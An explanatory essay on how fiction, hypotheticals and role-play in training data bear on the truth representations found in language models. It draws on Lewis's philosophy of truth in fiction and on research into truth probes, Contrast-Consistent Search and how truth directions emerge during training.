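# Fiction, hypotheticals and role-play in training text, and what language models come to represent as true

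## What it means for a statement to be true in a story

"Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is the right answer to a quiz question about Arthur Conan Doyle's detective stories. As a claim about London, it is false or, on some views of names that refer to nobody, neither true nor false. People easily keep the two apart. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in a vast body of text that mixes claims about the world with claims about fiction, often without marking which is which. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these models that differ between true and false statements. It is unclear whether "true" here means true of the world or true in whatever story, supposition or role the text has set up.

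Call the story, assumption or role within which a writer means a statement to hold its *frame*. *Framed text* is text whose statements hold only in a frame: fiction, hypotheticals, role-play. *World truth* is whether a statement is true of the real world, and *truth in the frame* is whether it holds within the story, assumption or role at hand. Where the two differ, the statement is a *divergent claim*. For the Holmes stories the possibilities look like this:

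| Statement | Of the world | In the stories |
|---|---|---|
| London is the capital of Great Britain | true | true |
| Holmes lives in Baker Street | false or empty | true |
| London never had a famous detective called Holmes | true | false |
| Holmes is a short-order cook in Paris | false or empty | false |
| Holmes has an average-sized liver | false or empty | open |

The claim that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street is divergent, meaning that it is true in the stories but not in the real world, or the reverse. The claim that London never had such a detective is also divergent, since it is false in the stories and true in the real world. This second claim is a useful example because it has an ordinary truth value and avoids the puzzle about names that refer to nothing. It is also true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, but explaining why takes some theory because the text doesn't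 say so.

### Lewis on truth in fiction

Philosophers commonly read the quiz answer as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". That longer sentence is plainly true, but the printed text alone does not determine what is true in a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives two reasons. A narrator may be unreliable, like Charles Kinbote in Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, so some of what the text states is not true in the story. Much is also true in a story without being stated. For example, Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but Holmes has one. We can't solve the problem by adding every truth about the world to the text and drawing the consequences, because one of those truths is that no such detective lived in London, which contradicts the stories.

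The philosopher David Lewis proposed the account that later work either builds on or argues with. It uses possible worlds, complete ways that things might have gone, which one can compare by how much they differ from the actual world. Conan Doyle told his stories as fiction. In some other worlds a person tells the very same stories as known fact. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, took what is true in the stories to be what is true in those of these worlds that differ least from ours. More exactly, for a fiction F and a claim φ:

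A statement φ is true in a story F if and only if, among the worlds where someone tells F as known fact, some world where φ holds is closer to ours than every world where φ fails.

The analysis includes the telling of the story because a real man might, by accident, have done everything the Sherlock Holmes stories describe, and the stories would still be fiction. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, credited this objection to Saul Kripke and replied that an accident could make the stories true about Holmes's deeds, but not about where the stories came from.

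If closeness is measured from the actual world, facts that nobody involved knew can affect what is true in a story. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell-rope. If the snake is a Russell's viper and such vipers cannot climb ropes, then Holmes bungled the case, which no reader accepts. Lewis therefore offered an alternative that measures closeness from the worlds that fit the overt beliefs of the author's community, meaning beliefs that nearly everyone holds and nearly everyone thinks that everyone holds. Holmes is then right about the snake. But the alternative also implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that takes no stance on the question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from the work of Kendall Walton. A language model learns about the world mostly from what people have written, so the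 common-belief version probably better describes any "truth in the story" that a model could learn.

A story inherits most of its facts from the real world or from common belief about it. London is the capital of Great Britain in the Holmes stories because nothing in them contradicts that. The philosopher Stacie Friend holds that everything really true is also true in a story unless the work excludes it. Some truths in a story come from other fiction instead. Zombies stumble rather than run even in a story that never describes their gait, because that is a convention of the genre, and David Lewis allowed for truths that carry over from one fiction to another. Since truth in the world and truth in the story agree on so much, only claims on which they differ can give evidence of which one a model represents.

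Stories also leave many questions open, such as whether Holmes has an average-sized liver. Among the closest worlds where someone tells the Holmes stories as fact, his liver is average-sized in some and not in others, and neither group is closer than the other. So neither "Holmes's liver is average-sized" nor "Holmes's liver is not average-sized" is true in the stories. Blumberg and Holguín (2024) disagree. In *Fictional Reality*, they defend a theory on which every meaningful question about a work of fiction has a true answer, including how many hairs are on Holmes's head. They think this theory is needed to explain how people judge reports of what others believe or want when those reports contain fictional claims. Even if they are right, no reader could look up the number of hairs or learn it from any text, so the question stays open in practice for a system that learns from text.

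Occasionally a story supports two claims that contradict each other. Conan Doyle put Watson's wound in the shoulder in one place and in the leg in another, though Watson had only one wound. Lewis suggested in 1983 that one should split such a story into consistent fragments and count a claim as true in the story if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson has a shoulder wound, and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both. Lewis had earlier favoured counting only what is true in every fragment, but came to think that this rule discards too much of what the text explicitly states. For simple factual claims about the world, one expects either the claim or its negation to be true, but not both. In a story, it is possible for neither to be true or, on Lewis's later view, for both to be.

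### Fiction, hypotheticals and role-play

Fiction departs from fact in many places at once, often without a label. Philosophers and linguists have looked for a feature of style or syntax that marks a text as fictional, but each candidate also appears in nonfiction. One was free indirect discourse, in which third-person narration carries a character's own view of events; Hemingway used it in his early journalism. In 1980 the *Washington Post* printed "Jimmy's World", a substantially invented article by Janet Cooke, as news. It won her a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned, so the judges evidently saw nothing in the prose that gave it away. Many texts also mix fact and invention. Historical novels contain a good deal of accurate history, and Tacitus put made-up battle scenes into his histories. A human reader can usually tell from the cover or the shelf whether a book is fiction. A model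 may be given only part of the text, and then has to infer this from what the text describes.

A hypothetical changes one premise and keeps whatever that change doesn't affect, as when someone asks what would have happened if Hitler had won the war. Words such as "if" and "suppose" usually mark a hypothetical where it occurs. Lewis thought hypotheticals and stories were closely related. An earlier version of his theory of fiction was a section of his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, according to the University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month October 2018* (2018). In the postscripts, he called the philosopher's example "just a concise bit of fiction".

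Despite this likeness, a hypothetical inherits facts from the real world more strictly than a novel does, because the novel's genre can exclude some of them. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog gives the example of a romance that ends with the couple walking off into the sunset. It doesn't help the reader to think that they have a 42% chance of divorce. Nor does it help a reader of Agatha Christie to dwell on the murder rate among Miss Marple's acquaintances. Someone exploring a counterfactual, however, should ask about such probabilities.

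In role-play, the frame applies to a particular speaker, and another speaker in the same text may be outside it. A *persona* is a character that someone prompts or trains a model to speak as. For example, if an instruction at the start of a conversation casts the model as a ship's captain in 1750, "I was born in Bristol" may be true of the captain, although it is false of the program. A divergent claim like this one may appear many pages after the words that set up the persona.

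Lewis describes a puzzle about a song whose singer performs as Ugly Dave, an old one-eyed stockman who makes increasingly extravagant boasts about being the best at everything. Dave is lying in the song's story, but in the story he tells within it, he really is the best. Lewis thought the two levels were plainly different but admitted that he had no analysis of what keeps them distinct. Models that play characters raise the same difficulty, because a character can either tell the truth or lie about its fictional world, and in both cases the statement may be false in the real world.

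### How much training text is framed

Modern language models have been trained on novels from the start. OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels in popular genres like romance and fantasy, and Google trained BERT on the same novels plus the English Wikipedia. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces this history and compares BERT models trained with and without the novels. It also cites Alex Reisner's 2023 finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of LLaMA, Meta's model, were fiction. That share counts only books, and most training text now comes from web crawls.

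Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) give the best recent breakdown of web text by genre in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had large models label sample pages, trained small classifiers to imitate the labels, and ran the classifiers on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. One format, Creative Writing, includes short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics.

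The Creative Writing category is a poor measure of framed text. The scheme files film transcripts under Audio Transcript, along with court hearings and podcasts. A forum thread in which people play characters would presumably go under Comment Section. Song lyrics count as Creative Writing whether or not they tell a story. The topic labels don't help, because they classify text in a literary style by its subject. Hypotheticals have no format of their own, and many are single sentences inside a textbook or a piece of advice.

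Fan encyclopedias are perhaps the most interesting omission. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists fandom.com, which hosts such sites, among the most frequent domains in Common Crawl as of December 2025. Their pages state the facts of a story in the style of a reference work, so a format classifier would most likely label them as reference articles.

Wettig and colleagues also sorted the same pages without labels, by grouping pages whose numerical summaries, computed by a small model, were similar. The 24 clusters matched the topic labels much more closely than the format labels (about 0.46 versus 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match). Whether a page is a story or a report is mostly a matter of format, so the clusters did little to separate stories from reports. This result is about whole pages and does not bear directly on how a model represents the truth of a statement,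 but it is a small warning that the distinctions a reader cares about may not be the ones that stand out in the data.

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) studied narrative, rather than fiction, in finer detail. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, they scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on twelve features, such as how far events are told from a character's point of view. They describe the narrative content of such corpora as "largely unexplored". The scores spread 0.89 times as widely within an average format as in the whole sample, and 1.01 times as widely within creative writing, so knowing that a page is labelled creative writing does little to narrow down what kind of narrative it contains.

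The study has further limits as a way to count framed text. Personal blogs and user reviews score high on perspective, though most of their writers presumably mean what they report. Johnson and colleagues exclude hypothetical events from their definition of an event, so their event measures leave out suppositions. They also deliberately over-sampled narrative, so their proportions do not apply to Dolma itself. No one seems to have counted framed text directly, and even a good count would not show how many of its claims differ from fact, because much of what is true in a story is also true in the world.

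### Reading truth off a model's activations

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and updates these lists layer by layer. The lists at a given layer are the model's *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the activations encode some property of the text, the points for text with that property may lie to one side of the points for text without it, and the direction from one group to the other represents the property. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect a property from the activations. A *truth direction* is a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

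*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gave a clear early demonstration that language models represent whether a statement is true, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models, which newer systems have since surpassed. Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements from templates, such as that a given city is in a given country, that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, or that the Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". To find where the model represents truth, they ran it on a prompt that places Toronto in Canada and copied the activations at one position into a run on a prompt that places Chicago in Canada. They then measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The positions that mattered included the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where they supposed the model stores whether the whole statement is true.

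Their simplest probe needs only averages. Let $\mu^{+}$ be the mean activation over the true statements and $\mu^{-}$ the mean over the false ones. The truth direction is then

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

and the probe gives a new activation $x$ the score $\sigma(\theta^{T}x)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that $x$ lies towards the true end. Marks and Tegmark found that such probes carried over to statements on other topics about as well as more elaborate ones did, and that shifting activations along the direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

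When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed separate groups, even though the plotting method does not use labels. A feature that accounts for much of the variation in the activations has high *salience*, and a search without labels finds salient features first. But Marks and Tegmark had built each dataset so that little besides truth varied within it, whereas ordinary text varies in many other ways.

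Even with such clean material, showing that a direction tracks truth takes care. In the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along its opposite. The two kinds of statement shared a direction only in the 70-billion-parameter version. For statements about cities, truth also correlates at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion model assigns to the text, so a probe trained on those statements alone might be detecting likely text instead of truth. Adding "not" to the statements changes the correlation to −0.63, because the country with the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Training on statements together with their negations helps to separate truth from likelihood.

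The averaging probe needs people to label which statements are true. A *label-free method* sorts statements into true and false without human labels, using only structure in the model. It usually works from *contrast pairs*, each of which is one question or claim completed in two opposite ways, such as "Yes" and "No". Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the best-known such method, looks for a direction that confidently assigns opposite truth values to the two halves of each pair.

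Marks and Tegmark used uncontroversial factual statements with no story around them. For such statements, truth in the world and truth in the frame agree, so the results are equally consistent with a model that represents what is true of the world and one that represents what holds in the text at hand. They leave open whether learning to predict framed text gives a model an internal sense of "true in this frame" that competes with "true in the world", and, if a model has both, which one a label-free method finds. A researcher with labels can choose world truth by labelling the examples that way, but without labels the result depends on which structure the search happens to pick up.

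## Three views of what models learn from framed text

A label-free search can find only structure that is in the model, so its result depends on what the model learns from framed text. Few authors have studied how fiction in the training text affects a model's representation of truth. The most relevant arguments come from wider debates about whether a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, whether language models have beliefs, and what CCS detects. These arguments suggest three views, though applying any of them to stories requires a further inference.

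The first view is that a model represents what is true within the current role or text, so it has several rival representations of truth. The second is that it represents truth about the world separately and marks where a text departs from it. The third is that a model may have no single feature for truth, and probes detect various properties that correlate with it.

A *feature* here is any property of text that a model encodes in its activations. A *truth-like* feature takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. World truth is truth-like, and so is truth in the Holmes stories, at least on questions that the stories settle.

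### Truth for the role at hand

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, estimates which words would come next if the text so far came from the same body of writing as its training data. A developer can turn it into a chatbot by placing a short script before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would write. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe this as role-play. They attribute the range of characters a model can play to its training text, which includes novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and newspaper articles.

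Shanahan and colleagues also apply their account to factual answers. In their view, a chatbot asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable assistant would. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France as the champions, which they treat as playing a well-informed person from 2018. They describe a base model as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath its characters.

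The model also doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They suggest that it likewise keeps a range of characters open and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. By extension, an opening paragraph that could come from a memoir or a novel would leave both kinds of narrator possible, each with a different standard for what is true.

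Shanahan and colleagues describe behaviour and take no stance on whether a model represents its characters internally. One could extend their account to truth features by arguing that a model predicts a character's next words more easily if it encodes what is true for that character, but this is an inference. Applying the account to current chatbots is also an inference, because Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models and say it is unclear how well their account holds after further training.

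In a 2022 response to CCS, Robert Huben argued that because GPT models are good at role-play, they will capture much of the diversity of human viewpoints, and that each viewpoint may have its own truth-like feature inside the model. There could be hundreds of these features, including an anarcho-syndicalist one and a Caesaropapist one (Caesaropapists want the state to rule the church). They would conflict in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben thought it would be hard for CCS to find the feature for the model's own knowledge among them, and hard for people to recognise it if CCS did. His examples are ideologies, but the argument applies equally to fictional worlds, such as that of a detective series. He offered no experiment, but he allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the others and wanted someone to test this.

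Some people go further and hold that training on prediction alone produces only simulations of human writers. On this view, a base model has no hidden knowledge to find. The closest thing would be a kind of average of human opinion, before the context shifts it.

The best experimental support for the first view comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that during a role-playing conversation, a direction for factuality can reverse for the claims the conversation is about. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations reorganise to fit the role, which they distinguish from a deeper change in the model's knowledge or "beliefs". They describe one direction whose contents change with the role, whereas Huben imagined many truth-like features side by side. They also saw much weaker shifts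 after stories that were plainly fiction. So their results support the first view better for role-play than for novels, which make up more of a base model's framed training text than chatbot conversations do.

If the first view is right, there is no particular reason to expect a label-free method to find what is true in the world. It will find whichever truth-like feature stands out most in the material, and a vivid character can make the wrong one stand out. When experimenters added a character called Alice, who always gives wrong answers about companies, about half of the probes tracked her answers instead of the truth, according to the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*.

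### World truth with the frame kept apart

The second view starts from the idea that representing what is true in the world is useful across many kinds of text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the paper that introduced CCS, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that training can lead a model to represent truth because truth helps with many tasks. They add that truth has a structure few other features are likely to share, since the answer to a clear-cut question can't be both "Yes" and "No". Another reason is that stories overlap with the real world, so a model could use a single encoding of where London is for both and add only that, in the Holmes stories, a detective lives in Baker Street.

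Burns and colleagues also argue that truth is salient, based partly on the results of a simple search. They subtracted the activations for one half of each contrast pair from those for the other, found the direction along which these differences varied most, and split the pairs by whether they fell above or below zero along it. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Such a simple search should rarely find truth if it were one weak feature among hundreds.

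But the datasets did little to test world truth against truth in other frames. Many of the questions are about a short passage, such as whether a film review is positive or which topic a news item belongs to. Two datasets ask for the continuation that best fits a short story or situation, so their "correct" answers are closer to truth in the frame than to world truth. CCS directions transferred well between most of the datasets, but a feature for "this answer fits the text" would explain this transfer at least as well as a feature for world truth.

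The closest thing to a frame that Burns and colleagues tested was a misleading prompt, which opened with a series of wrongly answered questions. With this prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the result expected under the second view, in which the prompt changes the output but not the representation. The evidence is thin, though, because most of the other models kept answering about as well as before, so there was no gap for CCS to reveal. Burns and colleagues also report that opening with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

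Collin Burns, the paper's first author, argued separately that very capable models should have only a few truth-like features that are consistently present. On a random question, it might help a model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think it true. It would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates would think it true, unless the prompt asks about him. Researchers could find these few features by running CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and then work out which one is the model's own belief. Burns imagined two to eight candidates, and thought that narrowing the search to even 1,024 would solve most of the problem.

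Burns proposed telling the candidates apart with questions that no human can answer. A feature for what a human would say should not favor either answer, while a feature for the model's own belief could strongly favor one. He was forecasting what would happen in models that know more than people, and guessed that the models of 2022 might have only something like "what a human would say is true".

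Burns's argument was not about fiction, and it supports only part of what the second view needs. A model has little reason to compute "true in the Holmes stories" for an ordinary question, just as it has little reason to compute "true according to Bill Gates", so we shouldn't expect it to compete with world truth all the time. Inside a Holmes story, however, the model has reason to compute it on every page, and the argument gives no reason to think that world truth remains the more salient of the two. His test for separating candidates doesn't help either, because a feature for truth in the stories would assign high confidence to the claim that Holmes lives in Baker Street.

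One reply to Burns tried to show that the number of candidates could be enormous. Suppose a model encodes $d$ facts, each along its own axis, so that fact $i$ is the vector $e_i$ and its negation is $-e_i$. Let $\theta$ be any direction whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. Then

$$\theta \cdot e_i = \theta_i \quad\text{and}\quad \theta \cdot (-e_i) = -\theta_i,$$

so $\theta$ gives a confident answer about every fact and the opposite answer about its negation. There are $2^d$ such directions, one for each way of calling the $d$ facts true or false. One of them is world truth. Another agrees with world truth except on the divergent claims of the Holmes stories, where it has the opposite sign, and that one is truth in the stories.

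The person who proposed this construction doubted that real models encode facts so neatly, but did expect them to encode groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and the other rejects. A direction could combine these groups in many ways. The natural defence of Burns is that he was counting the features that a model does compute. A model of limited size can compute only so many, so nearly all of these directions are features it could have but doesn't compute. I think this defence is valid but incomplete, because a search that checks only for confident, opposite answers can't tell directions that match computed features from those that don't.

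Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran the closest thing to a direct test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They found that training a model to speak as a historical figure changed its statements much more than its representation of truth. In the model's activations, the direction that separated falsehoods the figure would endorse from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, as we would expect if a model encodes "this character accepts it" separately from "it is true". They suggest that such training only points the model at a character it already contains. They also report exceptions in which heavier training changed the representation of truth, and they acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

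If the second view is right, label-free methods are promising. World truth should usually be the most salient feature with the right structure, and any others should be few enough for a researcher to examine one by one.

### No single truth feature

A probe that sorts true statements from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that researchers can only label statements that they clearly know to be true or false. The true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to the scientific community. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed", or "true or asserted in textbooks", would score just as well on the labelled statements. A probe that had partly learned to recognise the style of a reference work would tend to count a fan encyclopedia's claims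 as true, even those that are true only in the fiction.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained the probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements in a separate set of scientific facts. On negated versions of such statements, like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific facts and a set of labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts still only reached 53% to 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not reliably elsewhere.

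CCS did no better on their material. They trained CCS probes on contrast pairs made of simple sentences and their negations. The probes met the method's own standard almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible accuracy. In two of the three layers they report, the probes had largely learned to detect the word "not". In one of these layers, plain sentences scored 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01. Burns and colleagues had designed CCS to remove this difference by centring the two halves of the pairs separately, but that didn't work here.

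A better version of that step might fix the problem with "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann agree. Their deeper objection is that coherence can't single out truth. The probability of any claim and the probability of its negation add up to 1, and this applies to compound claims too. So for a statement $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have,

$$\Pr(x \lor P(x)) + \Pr(\lnot x \land \lnot P(x)) = 1.$$

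The properties "true, or stated in the Holmes stories" and "true and commonly believed" pass the same test as truth. Checking the other laws of probability would exclude some such properties, but far from all. This is a point of logic, so it applies to larger models too, although the salience of truth relative to these other properties might change with size.

Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann say that a pattern in the activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it for its task, and it can misrepresent. A probe's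 accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's judgements by shifting its activations, which is evidence for the second.

Levinstein and Herrmann still do not deny that language models have beliefs. They think that tracking the truth could well help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question. Their results are also from 2023 and from one model. In Marks and Tegmark's work, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements shared a truth direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. This pattern fits a moderate version of the third view, in which a model may have several truth directions, some of which work for only one type of sentence, and larger models may have more general ones. How far even the most general direction applies to fiction would still be an open question.

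In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) also criticise existing methods, which they think rest on three flawed assumptions. They propose a probe with more than two classes. Fiction gives another reason to use more than two, because a search that requires a confident answer to every question will produce one about the size of Holmes's liver, which the stories leave open.

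Label-free methods are least reliable if the third view is right. A search may find different properties in different datasets, and a direction's close match with world truth on plain factual statements is weak evidence of what it tracks inside a story.

### Where the views disagree

The views lead to different expectations on four points, which experiments can address:

| | Truth follows the role | World truth kept apart | No single truth feature |
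|---|---|---|---|
| What prediction rewards | Encoding what holds for the current speaker or story | Encoding world truth, plus a marker for the frame | Using whatever cues work in each kind of text |
| Well-known fiction, with no frame in the prompt | May look true, since most text about it is framed | Looks different from real-world truth | Depends on how familiar or likely the wording is |
| A frame in the prompt | Divergent claims change sides | Output changes, the truth direction mostly doesn't | Effects vary with the wording and the probe |
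| Training inside a frame | Carries over wherever the role does | Changes little outside the frame | Probe scores may move without a change in belief |

It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it encodes what is true in a story directly or encodes what is true in the world plus a set of exceptions. Either would let it work out what holds in a Holmes story equally well. Which one training favours should depend on how often texts contain claims that differ from what is true in the world, and how clearly they mark those claims.

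Holmes's address alone is a poor test of the second view, because texts repeat it so often that a direction for likely wording would also classify it as true. "London never had a famous detective called Holmes" is a useful addition, because a direction for truth in the stories would classify it as false. Its unfamiliar wording could produce the same result, so a good test also needs real-world claims with equally rare wording.

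The two versions of the first view lead to different predictions when the prompt contains a frame. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, divergent claims should switch sides along the original truth direction. If Huben is right, that direction could stay the same while a direction for the character or story becomes more salient. An unchanged truth direction would therefore count against Lampinen and colleagues' version but not Huben's. The frame would still matter for label-free methods, because a search carried out inside it might find the character or story direction instead.

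Training inside a frame, such as role-play, also makes it hard to tell what a model represents as true. A model that repeats a character's claims in a new conversation may still be playing the character, so the test has to take it out of the role. Probe scores alone won't settle the question, because a probe might detect something other than whether the model represents a claim as true. It helps to check whether the model also defends the claim when a user challenges it and relies on it when reasoning about something else.

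## What predicting framed text rewards

A language model in training assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and five bits if it was 1/32. Training changes the model to lower the average loss over the whole body of text.

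Prediction loss doesn't measure world truth. A model lowers its loss by expecting "Baker Street" when a Holmes story gives the detective's address, and by expecting the real address when a guidebook gives the British Museum's. Truth in the frame is therefore the more direct guide to what a text will state, and world truth helps only as far as the text agrees with the world. Truth in the frame is still an imperfect guide, because characters lie and some narrators are unreliable.

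It is also not obvious why prediction should reward a general feature for truth of either kind. A model that has memorised the capital of France can complete "The capital of France is" without representing whether anything is true. Prediction would reward such a feature only if tracking truth helped the model predict some of the text.

### How prediction can produce a truth direction

One proposal is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat, so a model that registers the first falsehood can better predict the second. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and show in a very small model how this pattern could lead to a truth direction.

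Their evidence that real text has this property comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each mentioned event was. Of the 71,274 mentions with a "certain" label, 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected if falsehoods were independent. This is weak support, because a "false" event in this labelling scheme is one that the article itself presents as not having happened, so an accurate report on a cancelled concert tour could contain several.

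The model uses artificial sequences of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital city of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose a model has memorised all the correct attributes and must predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, it can give $g(x')$ a probability of only about $\rho$. If it checks whether $y$ is the correct attribute for $x$, it knows which kind of sequence it is reading. It can then be almost sure of $g(x')$ after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. As the number of possible attributes grows, the average saving approaches

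$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is a full bit when half the sequences are false and about 0.08 bits when 1% are.

The simplest version of their model has one layer of attention, the step in which a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) combines information from earlier tokens. Write $e_x$ for the direction that stands for subject $x$, and $u_y$ for the direction that raises the predicted probability of attribute $y$. After training, the two tokens of the first pair contribute roughly

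$$x:\; -\alpha_1 e_x+\beta_1 u_{g(x)} \qquad\qquad y:\; \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2 u_y,$$

where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject for which $y$ is correct and all the coefficients are positive. If $y$ is the correct attribute of $x$, both contributions lie along the same two directions with opposite signs, so they largely cancel. If $y$ is wrong, there are four separate pieces and nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is therefore greater for a false pair, by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2+2\beta_1\beta_2$.

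A linear probe can't detect a difference in length directly, but the next step in the network, layer normalisation, makes it detectable by dividing the whole vector by its length. The vector contains a fixed part that marks the token's position in the sequence, and after the division this part is larger if the original vector was shorter. If all four coefficients equal 1, for example, it is about 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the two cases at this position. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in $g(x')$ after a true pair, which is how the truth signal lowers the loss.

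When they trained every part of such a model, with 512 subjects and 1% false sequences, learning had two phases. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and then predicted them with near certainty even in false sequences, where they were almost always wrong. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the overconfidence in false sequences fell at about the same time. This order makes sense, because the model needs a memorised answer before it can check the text against that answer. The second phase came later when false sequences were rarer, but it still occurred when they made up only 0.1% of sequences, and did not occur when there were none.

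In this experiment, "truth" means agreement with what usually appears alongside a subject in the training data. The mechanism has no other information about the world. If nearly every text that mentions Holmes's address places it in Baker Street, that claim should pass the comparison as easily as a claim about Paris.

In a setup closer to real models, Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false. The models again memorised first and developed a truth direction later. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single direction would cover several types.

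One experiment measured the probability that Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, gave to the correct last word in sentences about the language a person speaks. The correct word was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations in one layer from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones tended to raise the correct word's probability again. So this model responds to false context as the hypothesis predicts, and the truth direction affects the response.

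They also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from different points in its training. They gave each copy a factual sentence to complete after either true or false context:

| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score for true versus false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
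| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The uncertainty column gives the difference in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three measures rose together for much of training, so the phases were far less distinct than in the small model. Uncertainty after false context did keep growing once memorisation had slowed. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia; the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise and don't claim that large models use it.

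### When the falsehoods agree with each other

The false sequences in this experiment are random, so the best the model can do after a false pair is become less certain. But a novel in which Tokyo is the capital of France will be consistent about it, so a model that recognises the novel can predict its claims with confidence.

The artificial data can be adapted to show the difference by replacing the random attributes with a second fixed set, $h(x)$, which gives each subject its attribute in one particular story. This variant is an illustration, not a reported experiment. If $g$ and $h$ disagree about every subject, identifying the kind of sequence still saves the model $H(\rho)$ bits. But the model now makes this saving by switching from $g(x')$ to $h(x')$, which requires the story's facts as well as a signal that the text is false. Since $h(x)$ is also a memorised answer, the model could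 learn to check a claim against either set.

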